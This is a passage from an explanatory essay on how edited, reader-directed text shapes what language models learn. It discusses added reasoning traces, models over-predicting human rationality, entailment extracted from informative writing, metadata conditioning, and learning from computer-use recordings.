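GPT-4o-mini is much stronger than the model in training, so some of the gain must come from its knowledge. The paraphrases with reasoning help measure how much, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too. They account for almost 14 of the 20 points gained on MATH. The remaining 6 came from keeping the thoughts separate from the text and attached to the passages they explain.

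Ruan and colleagues also had the small model write its own thoughts, after a short period of training on GPT-4o-mini's. For each chunk of text $X$ it drafted four candidate thoughts $Z$ and chose one at random, with chances in proportion to

$$w = \frac{p(Z, X)}{q(Z \mid X)}$$

The numerator is high if a thought is plausible in itself and makes the text easy to predict. The denominator is how likely the model was to write that thought, so dividing by it corrects for the model writing some thoughts more often than others. Training on the chosen thoughts gave a better model, which then wrote better thoughts, and the improvement continued for at least three rounds. So the method doesn't rely wholly on a stronger teacher.

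These results support the claim that missing reasoning makes mathematical text harder to learn from. They are consistent with the further claim that the reasoning is missing because people wrote for readers, but they don't establish it. Notes that people write for themselves, such as "Swap filter", leave out even more. Separating the two claims would require adding thoughts to private notes and to published explanations of the same material, then comparing how much the additions improve learning from each.

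The added thoughts also don't much resemble real work, because they supply definitions and derivations in a clean order with few signs of a wrong turn. A patient teacher would add the same things for a weak student, so the experiment could equally show that the pages weren't instructional enough. A thought that makes the text easy to predict also may not be what the writer was thinking, just as the best predictor of people's paths on the colored grid was not the best guide to their rewards.

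### Do models think people are too rational?

Editing removes mistakes as well as intermediate steps. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) suggest that models trained on edited text may get a false impression of how people behave. They asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems, such as choosing between a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $10. By their definition, a perfectly rational player always takes the option with the higher average payoff.

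People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting what people would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule but only about 0.61 with the real choices. GPT-4o also inferred people's tastes from their decisions, and its inferences agreed almost perfectly with those of human judges (0.97). People also treat others as more rational than they really are.

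The finding about gambles is solid for these models, but the suggested cause is untested, and two details in the same study count against it. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rational rule, so it doesn't always predict rational choices. When it reasons step by step, it may be calculating the average payoff and giving the result as its answer. And when Liu and colleagues asked it to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had actually chosen, so the model could produce less rational predictions whatever its training text looked like.

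Post-training is another possible cause. This later stage turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Every model that Liu and colleagues tested had been through it. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared base models with their post-trained versions on almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. The base models nearly always predicted people's responses better. Both versions share the same pretraining text, so the text can't explain the difference. The differences were small: 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But in one family, Qwen, the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, while the base models kept improving.

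That leaves the question open for gambles. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, the base model predicted people better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22. But post-trained models predicted better by about 2 to 1 on choices between lotteries, the kind Liu and colleagues studied, and by about 4 to 1 on single-round games. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training shifts predictions toward textbook answers, which helps where people behave roughly as the textbook says. Their models answered without reasoning first, so step-by-step calculation remains a good candidate for explaining the errors in predicting gambles.

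Only experiments that change the training data can test the role of text. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) did this with made-up arithmetic problems. The trained model's internal features predicted human choices best when numbers appeared in the problems as often as they do in real life. This shows that training data can matter, but because the data was arithmetic, the experiment did not compare edited with unedited prose.

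Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model further trained on transcripts of people's choices in experiments. It predicted people's behavior better even in tasks it had not seen, by about 0.28 standard deviations. The participants were mostly making choices and were not writing to impress a reader, so records of ordinary behavior can evidently correct a model's picture of people. It is still unknown whether edited text distorted that picture in the first place. The direct test would be to train one model on first drafts and another on the published versions.

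### What informative writing reveals about meaning

Writing for readers also has an advantage, at least in theory. If we know how writers decide what is worth saying, we can infer part of what their sentences mean from how often each one appears. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves this for entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

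They model a writer who believes $w$ about the world and picks a text $z$ that is informative and short:

$$P(z \mid w) \propto \exp\{\alpha\,[\log \ell(w \mid z) - \log \ell(w)] - c(z)\}$$

Here $\ell(w)$ is how strongly a reader believes $w$ before reading $z$, $\ell(w \mid z)$ is how strongly the reader believes it afterward, and $c(z)$ is the effort of writing the text. Since $\ell(w)$ is the same for every text, the formula amounts to $\ell(w \mid z)^{\alpha}$, as for the teacher in the grid experiments, with an added penalty for length.

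A sentence that tells the reader nothing new has only its cost to set against stopping. So if $x$ entails $y$, a writer who has just written $x$ is as reluctant to add $y$ as a writer who has just written $y$ is to repeat it. The theorem states that $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

$$\frac{P(x, y)}{P(x, \text{stop})} = \frac{P(y, y)}{P(y, \text{stop})}$$

Suppose people who write "I have a cat" are 200 times as likely to stop there as to write it again. If people who write "I have two cats" are also 200 times as likely to stop as to add "I have a cat", the ratios match, and we can infer that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". After "I have a dog", "I have a cat" adds new information, so people write it much more often and the ratios differ.

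The proof requires a known rule for choosing sentences, but the writer doesn't have to be trying to inform anyone. The same paper considers a simpler writer, who picks true sentences at random with no reader in mind. The equation holds for that writer too, with both sides equal to 1.

It also needs an enormous amount of text. For four-word sentences, Merrill and colleagues calculate that estimating the ratios by counting would take about $10^{10}$ sentences, roughly the training data of GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would take ten million times as much. A language model might avoid this problem because it can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen.

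Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried this with real language models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* The test detected entailment better than chance, and was generally more accurate with better models. But on the broad collections of sentence pairs, the direction was reversed, and sentences entailed by the previous one were more likely than the theory predicts. The predicted direction held only for some constructions, such as sentences joined by "and" or "or".

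This is probably because real writers repeat themselves. The team took runs of six sentences from several sources and checked whether the first five entailed the last. They did in about one in 400 runs on Wikipedia and one in 50 in a collection of news articles. A writer who followed the model would write an entailed sentence less than once in 20,000 times. Of the examples the team examined, 44% were repetitions and 36% were summaries or conclusions.

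Those are things teachers do. The theorem assumes a reader who takes in every sentence the first time, while a real teacher allows for a reader who misses one. Merrill and colleagues added that allowance to the model, but it didn't explain the reversal. They found it more promising that writers might prefer to give both an explanation and its conclusion because the explanation makes the conclusion easier to absorb. That idea doesn't yet predict which constructions will reverse, and errors in the language models' probabilities could also be causing the reversal. The theory so far shows what could be learned from ideally informative writers, but the corpus shows that real writers don't write that way.

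### Telling the model where a text came from

A developer who doesn't want to throw text away can label it, as a robot team can label its recordings. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each document's web address in front of it for most of pretraining, then leaves the addresses out for the last part so that the model also learns to work without them. This made pretraining up to 33% faster. After training, adding a suitable address to a prompt improved some results and reduced harmful output.

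A web page's address shows where its text came from, which is some evidence of why it was written. Most pages on a recipe site are for people who want to cook. The address is less informative on a forum, where the same one can cover both a patient answer to a beginner and a joke about the beginner.

Labels can also do harm. Without a label, a model has to work out from the text so far, $x$, what kind of source $u$ it is reading before it can predict the next token $a$:

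$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_u P(u \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, u)$$

After "Drain the tank", a private note might continue with "Swap filter", while a guide for beginners might continue with a warning about the valve. A model that always sees the label never needs to learn $P(u \mid x)$, because the label already gives it $u$. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that, among models trained on artificial languages, those trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden source from a short prompt and caught up only when the prompt was longer.

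An intent label would probably behave the same way. It could keep a writer's private shorthand out of answers meant for beginners, but the model might get worse at recognizing unlabeled lessons. Leaving the label off some documents throughout training, as Ai and colleagues did with their robots, should reduce that risk. Neither of these two studies labeled why a text was written, so the benefit of doing so is a guess.

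### Recorded computer use

A recording of someone using a computer preserves some of what finished text leaves out. If an analyst writes a report while software logs the screen, keyboard and mouse, the log includes the paragraphs she deleted and both times she looked up the same figure. A model can learn to operate a computer by imitating the actions in such logs.

Many recordings show the screen but not the user's keystrokes and mouse movements. In 2022 OpenAI trained a model to infer these actions from video of the game Minecraft. The model learned from about 2,000 hours of play by contractors, recorded along with their keystrokes and mouse movements. It then labeled about 70,000 hours of online video for another model to imitate. The labels don't show why the players acted as they did, and people who post videos of a game may be playing for their viewers.

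Someone presenting a software tutorial may copy a cell by opening the menu and pointing at the command, because viewers can't see a keyboard shortcut. An accountant doing ordinary work would just press two keys. A clone of the presenter will keep using the slower menu method even when nobody is watching.

The accountant's recording may include a workaround for a bug in one company's software, and a model could easily copy that workaround elsewhere.

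Ordinary recordings should help most with errors, because presenters usually cut failed logins and frozen windows from tutorials. If each step of a twenty-step job has a 5% chance of producing an unexpected message, 64% of jobs will include at least one, and a model trained only on edited tutorials will have no examples of people dealing with them. Unedited recordings of lessons would also contain such moments, so this advantage comes from the lack of editing rather than the absence of a pupil.

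Screen recordings could also make intent unusually easy to study. The same employee might process an invoice in the morning and record a training video about invoices in the afternoon, on the same computer with the same software. If the employer keeps the instructions for both tasks, the recordings can serve as paired episodes, which a robotics team would have to set up specially.
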